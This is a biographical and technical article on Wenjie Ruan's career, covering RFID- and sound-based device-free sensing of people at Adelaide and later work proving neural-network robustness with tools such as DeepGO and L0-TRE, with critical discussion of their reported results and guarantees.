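# Wenjie Ruan: career and research, from device-free sensing to neural-network verification

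## Education, academic posts and basic concepts

Wenjie Ruan (阮文杰) is a computer scientist who works on the reliability of neural networks, the trained programs behind most current image-recognition and language software. Since 2018 Ruan has mainly studied how to show, by mathematical proof where possible, that a network's output will stay the same when someone slightly alters its input. Ruan's earlier research, at the University of Adelaide, used radio and sound signals to work out where people are in a building and what they are doing, without requiring them to wear or carry anything. Ruan moved to the University of Oxford in 2017, later held posts at Lancaster and Exeter, and was then affiliated with Liverpool.

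Ruan's entry in dblp, a public index of computer science papers, shows the change of subject. Most of the titles from 2014 to 2017 concern sensors and the data they produce. The last papers on device-free sensing and the first on verifying neural networks both appeared in 2018. By July 2025 the entry listed 23 journal articles, 55 conference papers and a textbook, not counting preprints.

### From control engineering to Lancaster

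Ruan first trained in control engineering, the design of systems that keep a machine or process in a wanted state by measuring and correcting it. According to *阮文杰*, a Chinese-language staff page at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Ruan earned a bachelor's degree in automation and a master's in control science and engineering, both at Central South University. Ruan wrote on a Lancaster staff page that, before the doctorate, he worked as a control system engineer at the Institute of Optics and Electronics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

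Papers from this line of work kept appearing for years. They include a 2016 article on controlling a ball that floats in a magnetic field, listed in Lancaster University's *Items where Author is "Ruan, Wenjie"*, and a 2018 article on drying cut tobacco. Both use a type of model called RBF-ARX, which predicts the next output of a process from its recent inputs and outputs. A small network of bell-shaped functions adjusts the model's coefficients as the process moves from one operating state to another. Ruan also used a related model during the doctorate, in a 2016 conference paper on forecasting seasonal time series.

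Ruan did a doctorate in computer science at Adelaide. The thesis, dated December 2017, was on locating people and recognising their activities without wearable devices. During the doctorate, Ruan spent six months on joint research at GreenOrbs, Tsinghua University's Internet of Things centre.

Most of Ruan's known awards date from this period. The fullest list is in the author note to Huang, Jin and Ruan's *Machine Learning Safety*, a Springer textbook from April 2023. It includes three awards for the sensing research: a Doctoral Thesis Excellence Award from Adelaide, a best-poster award at an ACM workshop on the Internet of Things and cloud computing, and a best-student-paper award at the International Conference on Advanced Data Mining and Applications. The last was presumably for a 2016 paper on recognising daily activities from smartphone sensors, since dblp lists no other paper by Ruan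 at that conference. USTC also lists a 2016 Chinese state scholarship for outstanding self-funded students abroad.

The Springer note also lists a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA) fellowship from the Australian Research Council. This three-year grant funds recent PhDs to do research at an Australian institution. The note gives neither a year nor a host university. Ruan's documented posts and affiliations after the PhD are all in Britain or China, so it seems likely that Ruan never took up the fellowship, though this is an inference.

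From 2017 to 2019 Ruan was a postdoctoral researcher in Oxford's Department of Computer Science, funded by a mobile robotics project of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. Ruan's Oxford page, *Wenjie Ruan*, dates from the end of that job, before the lectureship at Lancaster, and lists "Verification and Safety on Deep Learning" first among the research interests.

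At Lancaster, Ruan was a lecturer in the School of Computing and Communications, a post equivalent to assistant professor in the US. Ruan's list of interests there began with ubiquitous computing (computing built into everyday objects and places) and ended with the safety of neural networks. The PhD topics Ruan advertised began with machine learning for healthcare. Ruan continued to work on healthcare after turning to verification at Oxford, co-writing papers on predicting patients' outcomes from clinical records, including one on the severity of COVID-19 and another, in 2023, on mortality among dialysis patients.

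### Exeter, Liverpool and the present post

Ruan had probably moved to the University of Exeter by 2020, when Tianle Zhang, one of Ruan's doctoral students, began a PhD there. The firmest evidence for the post is the Springer note of April 2023, which lists Ruan as Senior Lecturer of Data Science, a rank between lecturer and professor, and director of the Exeter Trustworthy AI Lab.

After that the job titles stop and only affiliations remain. They point to Liverpool, though not all at once:

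- Zhang's doctorate switched from Exeter to Liverpool in 2023, and Zhang's own page places Ruan's Trustworthy AI Lab at Liverpool.
- In December 2024 Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, listed Ruan, a co-author, under both universities, with an Exeter e-mail address.
- In July 2025 dblp still had Exeter.
- In November 2025 Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, listed Ruan under Liverpool's Department of Computer Science alone. The e-mail address was at trustai.uk, which is not a university domain.

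A byline is good evidence of where an author works, but weak evidence of the terms of employment. The University of Liverpool's April 2025 computer science staff list, *Our Staff*, covers academic staff, research associates and honorary staff, but does not include Ruan. It lists Zhang as a research associate. Ruan may have joined the list later in 2025, or may hold an affiliation that it does not cover.

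The USTC page gives a USTC e-mail address for Ruan and lists Ruan as a master's and doctoral supervisor, which in China is a licence to supervise students, not a rank. It gives no job title or start date. The page is undated, but its newest papers are from 2023, and it includes Exeter among the places where Ruan worked after the PhD. This would fit an appointment in China from about 2023, whether full-time or not. However, neither the 2024 byline nor the 2025 one mentions USTC, which is evidence against a full move.

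The University of Exeter's undated *Academic and research staff* list does not include Ruan, but it also leaves out Ronghui Mu, who became a lecturer there in August 2024, so Ruan's absence is only weak evidence of having left. Ruan's last documented affiliation is Liverpool, in November 2025, and the last documented job title is senior lecturer at Exeter, in April 2023. None of these sources gives Ruan the title of professor.

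### The Trustworthy AI Lab and Xiaowei Huang

Mu took a PhD at Lancaster under Ruan, Leandro Soriano Marcolino and Qiang Ni, then worked at Liverpool as a postdoctoral researcher before becoming a lecturer at Exeter. Mu's papers with Ruan test or verify networks that process video and three-dimensional scans or make decisions for game-playing agents and robots. Zhang, another of Ruan's doctoral students, took a master's in statistics at Central South University, where Ruan had also studied, and has Jonathan Fieldsend as second supervisor. Other recurring co-authors on the group's papers include Fu Wang, who, like Ruan, was affiliated with both Exeter and Liverpool in December 2024.

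Ruan's group is easy to confuse with another, separately led group at Liverpool, the Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Laboratory. Xiaowei Huang, a professor of computer science there, founded the lab and, according to Huang's university profile, *Xiaowei Huang*, still leads it. A cyber-physical system is one in which software controls physical equipment, such as a self-driving car. The two groups have similar names, work on largely the same subject, and have shared members. Mu held a postdoctoral post in Huang's lab, and Zhang was a doctoral student in Ruan's while working as a research associate in Huang's.

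The two heads have worked together since Ruan's time at Oxford, where Huang also worked before Liverpool, according to a University of Liverpool page by Huang. They published their first joint papers in 2018, two of them with the Oxford computer scientist Marta Kwiatkowska, and have published at least one together every year since, up to 2025. Excluding preprints, dblp lists 61 publications by Ruan from 2018 on. Huang co-authored 25 of them, including surveys and the 2023 textbook as well as research papers. It would be hard to separate Ruan's part of that work from Huang's. Their stated aims are also similar. Huang wants every AI system in a safety-critical setting to come with a certified guarantee. Ruan's goal, as stated on the USTC page, is to measure how trustworthy and robust a model is, with theoretical guarantees, so that people can use it more safely.

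### Neural networks, adversarial examples and verification

The scope of such a guarantee is easiest to see in a small image classifier, such as a program that reads handwritten digits. Its input is a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Its output is ten scores, one per digit, and the digit with the highest score is the answer.

A **neural network** computes those scores in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by a set of weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. A training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the network labels most of a large collection of example pictures correctly. The trained network usually works well on new pictures that resemble the examples. Training doesn't establish what it will do with other pictures, and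 nobody can work that out by reading the weights, because there are too many and none has a meaning alone.

Suppose the network correctly labels a picture *x* as a 7, and each pixel can then be made lighter or darker by at most 0.1. A person would still see a 7 in every resulting picture. If the network labels any of them as a 1, that picture is an **adversarial example**, an input altered slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues write the altered picture as *x* + *δ*, where *δ* is the list of pixel changes, and limit the size of *δ* to a radius *γ*, here 0.1.

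**Robustness** is the absence of such failures. The network is robust at *x* if its answer is 7 for every *δ* within the limit. Robustness depends on the input and the set of changes considered. The same network may be robust at this 7 for changes up to 0.1 but not 0.2, or fail at 0.1 on a 7 in someone else's handwriting. The definition is strict, since a single misclassified picture in the set violates it. *PRBench* is about a looser measure that Ruan's group took up in later work, the probability that a randomly altered picture keeps its label.

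One of the two ways to check whether the network is robust at *x* is **testing**, which means running the network on some of the altered pictures. Testing cannot cover them all, because even if each pixel could take only three values (0.1 darker, unchanged or 0.1 lighter), there would be 3⁷⁸⁴ pictures, or about 10³⁷⁴. Picking pictures at random is much less effective than running an attack, a search that keeps changing the pixels in whatever direction increases the network's error. In *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety*, Huang groups attacks and testing together as falsification. Finding one adversarial example proves that the network is not robust, but failing to find one does not prove that it is robust, because a better search might have succeeded.

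Experiments by Wang and colleagues on ten driving systems show how much the choice of search matters. These systems combine pictures from several cameras into an overhead map of nearby objects. Earlier studies had applied random disturbances to such systems, and one system, BEVDet, had held up well. Wang and colleagues instead used an optimisation algorithm to search for the most damaging settings of geometric distortion, colour shift and motion blur, all of which a real camera might meet. With the settings it found, BEVDet's detection precision fell to zero.

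**Verification** means proving that the property holds for every input in the set, including untested ones. One way is to calculate bounds on the scores. Suppose the bounds show that, for any pixel changes within 0.1, the score for 7 never drops below 4.1 and no other digit's score rises above 3.6. Then the network always chooses 7, and no adversarial example exists within that limit. If the calculated ranges overlap, there may be an adversarial example, or the network may be robust and the bounds too loose to prove it. Tighter bounds can resolve the doubt, but they take more computing time, which can make a proof impractical for large networks.

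## Sensing people without wearable devices: the Adelaide research

Ruan's doctoral research was about supporting elderly people who live alone. A system that calls for help after a fall, or detects that someone has stopped cooking, has to track where the resident is and what they are doing. Many systems used a sensor worn on the body, but someone has to charge it and the resident has to remember to put it on, which is hard for a person with dementia. Cameras avoid this problem, but they intrude on privacy and work badly in the dark. *Device-free Human Localization and Activity Recognition for Supporting the Independent Living* (Ruan, 2017) therefore turned to device-free sensing, which doesn't require the resident to wear or carry anything.

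Most of the systems in the thesis use passive radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, which are battery-free radio labels that respond when a reader's signal powers them. Industry uses such tags to track containers in transit and cars on an assembly line. Ruan's tags were 1 by 10 cm strips that cost about five to ten cents each, and the reader was an ordinary commercial model.

The four headline results all come from small trials:

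| Task | Headline result | Where | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locating a person | 95% on average | A furnished house: two bedrooms and a kitchen | 3 |
| Recognising 12 activities | Nearly 99% | A laboratory and a bedroom | 3 |
| Detecting falls | 90.8% | One bedroom | 2 |
| Recognising six hand gestures | Up to 96% | A laboratory, living room, bus, café and office | 5 |

### How tags on a wall locate a person

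An antenna sends out a radio wave, which gives each tag just enough power to reply by changing how it reflects the wave. For each reply, the reader records the tag's identity, the time and the strength of the received signal (RSSI). The RSSI changes when a body blocks or reflects the signal. The reader polled the tags twice a second, so the 34 tags in the house produced a list of 34 RSSI values every half-second.

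In empty space, the power of the returning signal falls with the fourth power of the distance to the tag, because the signal weakens on the way there and again on the way back. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the power to one sixteenth. In a furnished room, the signal also bounces off walls and appliances. Ruan found that even a ninth-degree polynomial could not describe how signal strength varied with distance there, and instead had a model learn the patterns from examples.

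To collect the examples, Ruan divided the floor into squares, recorded the tags' signal strengths with nobody present, and then recorded them again while a person spent two minutes in each square. The method that worked best, *k*-nearest neighbours, was also one of the simplest. It compares a new list of signal strengths with all the stored ones, finds the *k* most similar, and picks the square that most of them came from.

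Following a moving person is harder, but walking speed limits where they can go. Someone walking at less than a metre per second must, half a second later, be in the same square or a neighbouring one. Ruan turned the votes into probabilities by giving closer matches more weight. Suppose the three best matches are two recordings from beside the bed, at distances 1 and 2, and one from the doorway, at distance 1. The weights are 1 + ½ for the bed and 1 for the doorway, so the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. A search procedure called the Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable route that uses only permitted moves. Ruan and colleagues had presented a version of this system, TagTrack, at a conference in 2014.

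In a test area of 3.2 by 4.8 metres, the estimated position was wrong by 0.64 metres on average. In the furnished house, the error was 1.07 metres, compared with 1.66 metres for SCPL, a rival tracking method that Ruan ran on the same task. The detailed results show that the 0.64-metre figure is for the test area, although the introduction to that chapter gives it for the house.

Furniture and metal appliances caused much of the trouble. In a pilot in a furnished bedroom, tags alone identified the right square only about 80% of the time. Ruan's remedy was to put touch, light and motion sensors on household objects, since a person who has just opened the fridge is almost certainly standing near it. By Bayes' rule, if the two kinds of evidence are independent once the square is known and every square is equally likely beforehand, then

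P(square | signals, events) ∝ P(signals | square) × P(events | square).

The combined system, which used tags and sensors on objects, reached the 95% in the table and cut the tracking error in the house to 0.58 metres. The thesis abstract, however, credits the 95% to an "RFID-based system". The object sensors can help only when the resident touches something that has one.

The 95% also comes from a fairly easy test. Ruan randomly split the recordings from each square into training and test data. Two readings of the same person in the same spot, taken half a second apart, are likely to be almost identical, so many test readings probably had a near copy in the training data. The tracking trials are better evidence. Three people of different heights and weights each walked three everyday routes, such as from bed to fridge, 20 times.

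### Activities and falls

To recognise activities, Ruan put nine tags on a wall in a three-by-three grid, with the antenna facing them and the person in between. The bottom row distinguished falls to the left from falls to the right much better than the top row did. Some tags' signals rose and fell together, so two of the nine were unnecessary. In the laboratory, the best seven tags gave an accuracy of 99.18%, about the same as the 99.04% from all nine. Accuracy in the bedroom was above 98%.

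These figures are for one activity at a time, such as sitting while leaning left or lying in bed. When participants went through a sequence of activities, which is closer to what monitoring an elderly relative would involve, accuracy dropped to 72% in the laboratory and 70% in the bedroom. The system took about 3.5 seconds to detect a change of activity. Participants still held each activity for 30 or 60 seconds, which is more regular than daily life.

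Examples of falls are hard to collect, so Ruan's fall detector, TagFall, instead learns four normal activities (sitting, standing, lying and walking) and treats a reading that fits none of them as a fall. Each reading is a point in a space with one axis per tag, and the readings for each activity form a cluster. From a point inside a cluster, the other points lie in every direction, so the angles between pairs of them vary widely. From a point far outside, they all lie in roughly the same direction, so the angles vary little. TagFall calculates this variation for a new reading against each of the four clusters and raises an alarm if all four results are outside the normal range.

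To work out which way a person fell, TagFall compares the four seconds of signals after an alarm with recorded falls, stretching or compressing them in time to get the best match. It identified the direction correctly in 87.5% of 96 falls. It was least accurate on forward falls, which it confused with falls to the side.

The thesis abstract gives TagFall's 90.8% detection rate without a false-alarm rate. Both are needed to judge a fall detector, since a device that sounded constantly would detect every fall. The chapter on TagFall gives the missing rate. Two people aged 27 and 28 staged 120 falls, and TagFall detected 109. It also raised a false alarm in 12.1% of 3,492 ordinary events, or about 420 times, so roughly four out of five alarms in the trial were false.

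At home, a much larger share of alarms would be false, because real falls are rare. Ruan cites an estimate that a third of people aged 65 and over fall each year, so a resident might go all year without a fall. If the resident's day contained 100 events like those in the trial, a 12.1% rate would mean about 12 false alarms a day, which few households would tolerate. The design lets the resident cancel an alarm, and TagFall then adds the readings to its examples of normal activity, but Ruan reports no test of how much this helps.

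TagFall beat the standard outlier detector Ruan compared it with, which caught 81.7% of the falls with a false-alarm rate of 16.3%. Narrowing the range that counted as normal raised TagFall's detection rate to as much as 98.2%, but false alarms increased steeply. Ruan seems to have chosen the final setting by looking at these same results, so the reported detection and false-alarm rates may somewhat overstate TagFall's performance. Falls staged by people in their twenties also may not resemble the real falls of 80-year-olds.

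### Filling in missing readings

Passive tags often fail to respond, because the signal that powers them is weak and a body or furniture can block it. Ruan developed a method for estimating the missing readings. It arranges the readings in a three-dimensional array, or tensor, with dimensions for row, column and time, where the rows and columns match the tags' positions on the wall. This preserves which tags are next to each other, both horizontally and vertically, which a table with one line per tag would not do.

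The method assumes that a few underlying patterns explain most of the true readings, and that large errors affect only a few entries. It splits the recorded block *O* into true readings *M* and noise *N* by minimising

‖*M*₍₁₎‖∗ + ‖*M*₍₂₎‖∗ + ‖*M*₍₃₎‖∗ + λ‖*N*‖₁,

while requiring *M* + *N* to equal *O* wherever a reading exists. The first three terms flatten the block into a table along each of its dimensions and measure how complex each table is, using the sum of its singular values. The last term adds up the sizes of the errors, and λ sets how heavily they count. The algorithm alternates between the two unknowns, improving *M* while *N* stays fixed and then *N* while *M* stays fixed, until the values settle.

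On artificial data with 30% of the entries corrupted, the tensor method's error was about a third of that of competing methods. To test it on real tags, Ruan collected 115,200 readings from a four-by-four array and hid a fifth of them. At that size, the method did about as well as a moving average, the usual simple fix. It was clearly better only when Ruan rearranged the readings to imitate much larger arrays, such as 20 by 20.

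The main results for locating people and detecting falls don't depend on this method. In both cases, Ruan entered zero for any tag that returned no signal.

### Gestures from echoes

The gesture system, AudioGest, uses sound instead of RFID. Ruan and colleagues presented it in 2016 at UbiComp, a conference on ubiquitous computing. It needs only the speaker and microphone already in a laptop, tablet or phone. The speaker plays a quiet 19 kHz tone, too high for most people to hear, and the microphone picks up the echo from a moving hand. As with a passing siren, the pitch rises when the hand approaches and falls when it moves away. The change in frequency is

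Δ*f* = 2*fv* cos θ / *c*,

where *f* is the frequency of the tone, *v* the speed of the hand, θ the angle between its path and the direction of the microphone, and *c* the speed of sound. A hand moving straight towards the microphone at one metre per second raises the pitch by about 112 Hz.

The echo is faint, so most of the processing is needed to isolate it. AudioGest cuts the recording into 46-millisecond slices and finds the frequencies in each. It rescales every slice to remove hardware drift, then subtracts the previous slice, leaving only the changes. It uses fixed rules to identify the gesture from the result. In a clockwise circle, for example, the hand approaches, recedes and approaches again, while an anticlockwise circle reverses the order. For a sweep across the device, AudioGest compares how long the hand spent approaching and receding.

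Ruan tested AudioGest on 2,700 gestures in a laboratory and another 1,200 elsewhere. Average accuracy was 94.15% in the laboratory and 89.67% on a bus, so the 96% in the abstract is a best case. AudioGest worked best with the hand within 10 cm of the device, and accuracy dropped to around 60% when the device stood upright. Ruan did not fully compare its accuracy with that of SoundWave, an earlier system based on the same effect, but showed two circling gestures in which SoundWave missed or misjudged part of the movement.

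AudioGest also estimates the speed, duration and range of a gesture, to allow more commands. The thesis gives the number of possible commands as 54 in some places and 162 in others. The larger figure appears to come from treating all three measurements as independent, but AudioGest calculates range by multiplying speed by duration, so 54 is the safer number.

### New people and new rooms

AudioGest follows fixed rules, so it needs no recordings of a new user, and the trials on buses and in cafés tested it in changed surroundings. The evidence for the RFID systems is weaker because none of their trials shows how they would work with a stranger or in an unfamiliar room. For the activity tests, Ruan trained on part of each participant's data and tested on the rest. The location tests used one house for both training and testing, and the fall tests used one bedroom and the same two people.

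That may have been a reasonable choice, because Ruan (2016), in *Unobtrusive human localization and activity recognition for supporting independent living*, described a system that would first discover the activity patterns of "a particular individual", and such a system does not have to work for everyone. Fitting can be quick for location. Five seconds of data per square gave 95.6% accuracy for a person standing still, so 25 squares would take about two minutes. TagFall needed much more effort because someone had to film a day's activities and label them by hand. Ruan did not test whether a fitted model keeps working after someone moves the furniture.

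More recent work suggests that reusing a model in a new setting is still difficult. Ghosian Moghaddam (2026), in *Device-free Human Activity Recognition for the Kitchen*, used Wi-Fi signals to recognise kitchen tasks. Transfer learning, which adapts a model trained on other data, reached only 39% accuracy, and Ghosian Moghaddam attributes this to a mismatch between the two datasets. Conventional machine learning on the kitchen data reached 68%, and better selection of signal features raised this to 80% for broad tasks such as storing food and washing pots, but accuracy for chopping and slicing potatoes stayed at 37%. The signals and tasks differ from Ruan's, so these results cannot show how far RFID accuracy would fall in another home, but they are a good reason not to expect 99% there.

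## Proving what a neural network can output: the Oxford research

Ruan had measured the accuracy of the Adelaide systems in trials, but at Oxford he turned to verification. The main paper from this period is *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska. It presents DeepGO, a tool that searches for the lowest and highest values a network can produce over a set of inputs.

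### From labels to ranges

A network *f* produces scores for an input *x*, and a function *o* turns those scores into a single number, such as the score for the digit 7. **Reachability analysis** computes the lowest and highest values of the combined function *w*(*x*) = *o*(*f*(*x*)) over a set of inputs *X′*, up to a chosen error tolerance ε. Since *w* is continuous and *X′* is a box with no gaps, *w* also takes every value between those two extremes.

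Whether a label can change is a question about one such range. Suppose the network gives input *x* the label *j*, and let *cᵢ* be its confidence in label *i*. For any other input *x′* in the set, the margin of the strongest rival is

*m*(*x′*) = max over rival labels *i* of [*cᵢ*(*x′*) − *cⱼ*(*x′*)].

When *m* is negative, *j* is ahead. The label therefore stays the same for every input in *X′* if and only if the maximum of *m* over *X′* is at most zero, counting a tie as a win for *j*. The computed maximum may be slightly off, and Ruan and colleagues put the error of the resulting decision at up to 2ε, so a maximum very close to zero doesn't show whether the label can change.

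Finding the true maximum or minimum is the hard part. A network's output has many dips, and the usual method of following the slope downhill can end in one that is not the lowest. Testing more points doesn't solve this by itself, because the output could be higher or lower between them.

The **Lipschitz constant** *K* rules that out. It is an upper limit on how fast the output can change:

|*w*(*x*) − *w*(*y*)| ≤ *K*|*x* − *y*|.

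If *K* is 1.5, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.15. Earlier researchers had shown that networks built from some common layers have such a constant. Ruan and colleagues extended this result to sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent and softmax layers, which the rival verifiers of the time could not handle.

### The search with one input

With a single input between *a* and *b*, DeepGO first evaluates *w* at the two ends. Each tested point *y* then gives a lower bound on the whole function,

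*h*(*x*, *y*) = *w*(*y*) − *K*|*x* − *y*|,

whose graph is a tent with its peak at the tested value and sides of slope *K*. The function can't go below any of the tents, so at each *x* the highest tent is the best available bound. Together the tents form a sawtooth line under the function. The lowest tip of the sawtooth is a lower bound on the minimum, and the smallest value tested so far is an upper bound.

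DeepGO next evaluates *w* at the *x* where the lowest tip lies, which replaces one deep tooth with two shallower ones. It repeats this until the two bounds are within ε of each other. Between neighbouring tested points *y*₁ and *y*₂, the tip is at

*x* = (*y*₁ + *y*₂)/2 − (*w*(*y*₂) − *w*(*y*₁))/(2*K*)

and its height is

*z* = (*w*(*y*₁) + *w*(*y*₂))/2 − *K*(*y*₂ − *y*₁)/2.

An example is *w*(*x*) = (*x* − 0.3)² on the interval from 0 to 1, with *K* = 1.5. The true minimum is 0, at *x* = 0.3. The endpoints have values 0.09 and 0.49, so the first lower bound is 0.29 − 0.75 = −0.46 and the first upper bound is 0.09. The tip is at *x* ≈ 0.367, where *w* is about 0.0044. Testing that point raises the lower bound to about −0.228 and cuts the upper bound to 0.0044. The two new teeth are equally deep, and testing their tips (at about 0.212 and 0.521) raises the lower bound to −0.110. To find a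 maximum, DeepGO would run the same search on −*w*.

### Where *K* comes from

These bounds are valid because the steepest slope of *w* on the interval is 1.4, which is below 1.5. For a real network, nobody knows the steepest slope in advance. One safe choice of *K* is the product of limits calculated for each layer from its weights. This product is usually far too large, because it allows for every layer stretching its input as much as it can. A large *K* is still valid but makes the search slow. With *K* = 15 in the example, the first lower bound would be −7.21.

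Ruan and colleagues therefore also give a way to estimate *K* during the search. They take the steepest slope between neighbouring tested points and multiply it by a factor η a little above 1.

This can go wrong on the same example. If only the endpoints have been tested, the observed slope is 0.4, and multiplying it by 1.1 gives *K* = 0.44. The computed lower bound is then 0.29 − 0.22 = 0.07, which is above the true minimum of 0. The upper bound is 0.09, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the search would stop after these two evaluations and return a wrong answer as within tolerance.

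Ruan and colleagues argue that estimating *K* "does not compromise the convergence" because, as the number of tested points goes to infinity, the steepest observed slope approaches the true steepest slope, and η then raises the estimate above it. But in practice every search stops after finitely many steps, and the test that stops it relies on the same estimate of *K*. The procedure would not detect that the estimate was still too low.

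The argument also depends on the tested points filling the whole interval, but DeepGO is designed to avoid this. It stops testing between two points once the tip there is higher than the best value found. This is safe when *K* is proven, because nothing lower can be there, but if *K* is only an estimate, the search could miss a narrow dip however long it ran.

So DeepGO's output is a proof only if *K* is a proven upper limit. If *K* is an estimate, the output is a search result that is probably right in most cases. Ruan and colleagues do not state which kind of *K* they used in their experiments.

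### More inputs and larger networks

For several inputs, DeepGO nests one search inside another:

min *w*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) = min over *x*₁ of (min over *x*₂ of ( … min over *xₙ* of *w*)).

With two inputs, the outer search picks a value of *x*₁, an inner search finds the best *x*₂ for it, and the outer search uses the result to pick its next value. The errors from each level add up, so the total error grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. The number of network runs grows much faster. If every search needed 20 points, two inputs would take 400 runs and eight would take 25.6 billion. DeepGO avoids some of these runs by keeping all the unfinished searches open and always continuing the most promising one, but the problem is NP-complete in the number of inputs that may vary, so no known method is fast in every case.

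The size of the network matters much less, because DeepGO only runs the network and never translates its neurons into equations. A network that takes twice as long to run should take about twice as long to analyse, provided its output is no steeper.

Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with two earlier verifiers, Reluplex and SHERLOCK, on small networks with two inputs and one output. Reluplex turns a network into logical constraints and uses a solver to check whether any input violates a property. SHERLOCK computes output ranges by alternating between a local search and an exact solver.

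| Network | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 layer, 100 neurons | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 layer, 200 neurons | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 layer, 500 neurons | 17.8 s | Timed out | 6.8 s |
| 1 layer, 500 neurons | 7.6 s | Timed out | 5.3 s |
| 1 layer, 1,000 neurons | 7 min 58 s | Timed out | 1.8 s |
| 6 layers, 250 neurons | 9 min 48 s | Timed out | 15.1 s |

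DeepGO was on average 36 times as fast as SHERLOCK, but nearly all of that advantage came from the last two of the six test networks. On the first four together, DeepGO took 13.5 seconds and SHERLOCK took 29.7. The comparison is indirect because Ruan and colleagues copied the rival tools' times from the SHERLOCK paper and trained their own six networks on its data, so the tools may not have analysed identical networks. DeepGO ran on a laptop and the rival tools on a more powerful 23-core workstation, but the networks had only two inputs, which is close to the best case for DeepGO's nested search.

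The image tests show more about what DeepGO could do in practice. They used seven networks of 5 to 19 layers that read handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. In each test, eight chosen pixels could take any value from black to white while the other 188 stayed fixed. For one picture of a 0, the network's confidence could drop from 99.95% to 74.36% at worst, which left at most 25.64% for the other nine labels combined, so the network would still answer 0. For a picture of a 9, changing eight pixels could reduce a different network's confidence to 1.8% and make it answer 8. None of the seven networks was safe in every test.

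In the example of the handwritten 7, all 784 pixels could change by up to 0.1, rather than only eight. DeepGO would need searches nested 784 deep for this example.

### Changes to a few pixels

In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) studied how many pixels an attacker must change to alter a picture's label, if the attacker can choose which ones. They measured the size of a change by the number of pixels altered, however much each one changed. This count is called the *L*₀ or Hamming distance. For each picture they looked for the maximum safe radius, the largest number of pixels for which no alteration changes the label. The conference version of the paper followed in 2019.

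Their tool, L0-TRE, computes a lower and an upper bound on that number. For the lower bound, it tries a grid of brightness values for each pixel in turn and records how far the confidence in the correct label falls. If the worst case keeps its label, L0-TRE moves on to every pair of pixels, then every set of three. For the upper bound, it combines the most damaging changes until the label changes, then undoes any that were unnecessary. A user can stop it at any time and take the current bounds.

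The number of network runs needed rises steeply with the number of pixels changed at once. A 28-by-28 picture has 784 single pixels, about 307,000 pairs and 80 million sets of three. Testing ten brightness values per pixel therefore takes about 8,000, 31 million and 80 billion runs, respectively. L0-TRE processes them in large batches on a graphics processor, but Ruan and colleagues still changed up to three pixels only on 14-by-14 pictures and stopped at two on full-sized ones.

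The first round often gave a good estimate. On the small pictures, it estimated the average safe radius at 1.97 pixels, compared with a final figure of 2.1, and took under a tenth of a second per picture. When used to attack a network that classifies colour photographs, L0-TRE needed to change only 2.62 pixels on average.

The lower bound is less secure than the paper's theorem suggests. Between two brightness values on the grid, the confidence can dip below its value at both by up to *K* times half the spacing. A proof would need the label at the worst grid point to hold by more than that margin, but the algorithm as described checks only that the label doesn't change. It also checks only the input with the largest fall in confidence, though a smaller fall can change the label when a larger one doesn't. For example, a label that falls to 40% can still rank first if the other 60% is split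 among several labels, but one that falls only to 45% loses its place if a single other label has 55%.

Few-pixel verification has since improved a great deal. In *FOCUSBRANCH*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) bound the effect of whole families of pixel sets at once and split only the families whose bound is too loose. This avoids the grid. Grouping the sets matters because a 28-by-28 picture has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. They tested 13 image classifiers with 384 to 34,688 neurons, excluding pictures with a known adversarial example. Their tool proved robustness in 99.8% of the remaining cases for three changed pixels, 98.8% for four, 86.6% for five and 57% for six. They tested the largest network only with three changed pixels.

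Ruan also co-wrote two related papers with the Oxford group. One is on concolic testing, which alternates ordinary runs of a network with symbolic analysis to create inputs that activate neurons earlier tests missed. The other treats the search for the smallest harmful change to an image as a game in which one player picks a feature and the other picks the pixels to alter within it.

### Black-box models and control systems

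In 2023, Ruan's Exeter group extended DeepGO's search in two papers whose first author was Chi Zhang (not Tianle Zhang, Ruan's doctoral student). *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to recurrent networks, which process sequences, and to models whose weights are secret. The tool has access only to a model's confidence values, so it has to estimate *K* from observed slopes, which leaves the same gap in the guarantee. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) analysed networks that steer physical equipment, such as adaptive cruise control. Other tools pass an approximate range from each time step to the next, and the errors build up. Zhang, Ruan and Xu instead treated everything from the starting state to a given moment as one function and proved that it has a Lipschitz constant,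 though their upper bound on that constant grows exponentially with time. The search then runs over only the few numbers that describe the starting state, which suits a nested method. On average, their tool was 37 to 768 times as fast as three rivals, but it also estimates *K* during the search.

### Verification in 2026

In 2018, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska could present DeepGO as the tool for large networks because most rival tools could handle only a few hundred neurons. DeepGO has since largely lost that advantage. The leading verifiers now use bound propagation, which uses the network's weights to calculate bounds on the values in each layer in turn.

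*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of the main difficulty. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂, which both lie between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds the two results. The sum is 2*x*₁, so it stays between −2 and 2, but a method that treats the two ranges as unrelated gets −4 to 4. Better methods carry formulas in the original inputs through the layers, so that *x*₂ cancels out. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as a certain neuron being active or inactive, and bounds each case separately.

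Bound propagation easily handles small changes to every pixel at once, which a nested search can't. It scales poorly with network size, because the number of cases can double with each neuron that might be on or off.

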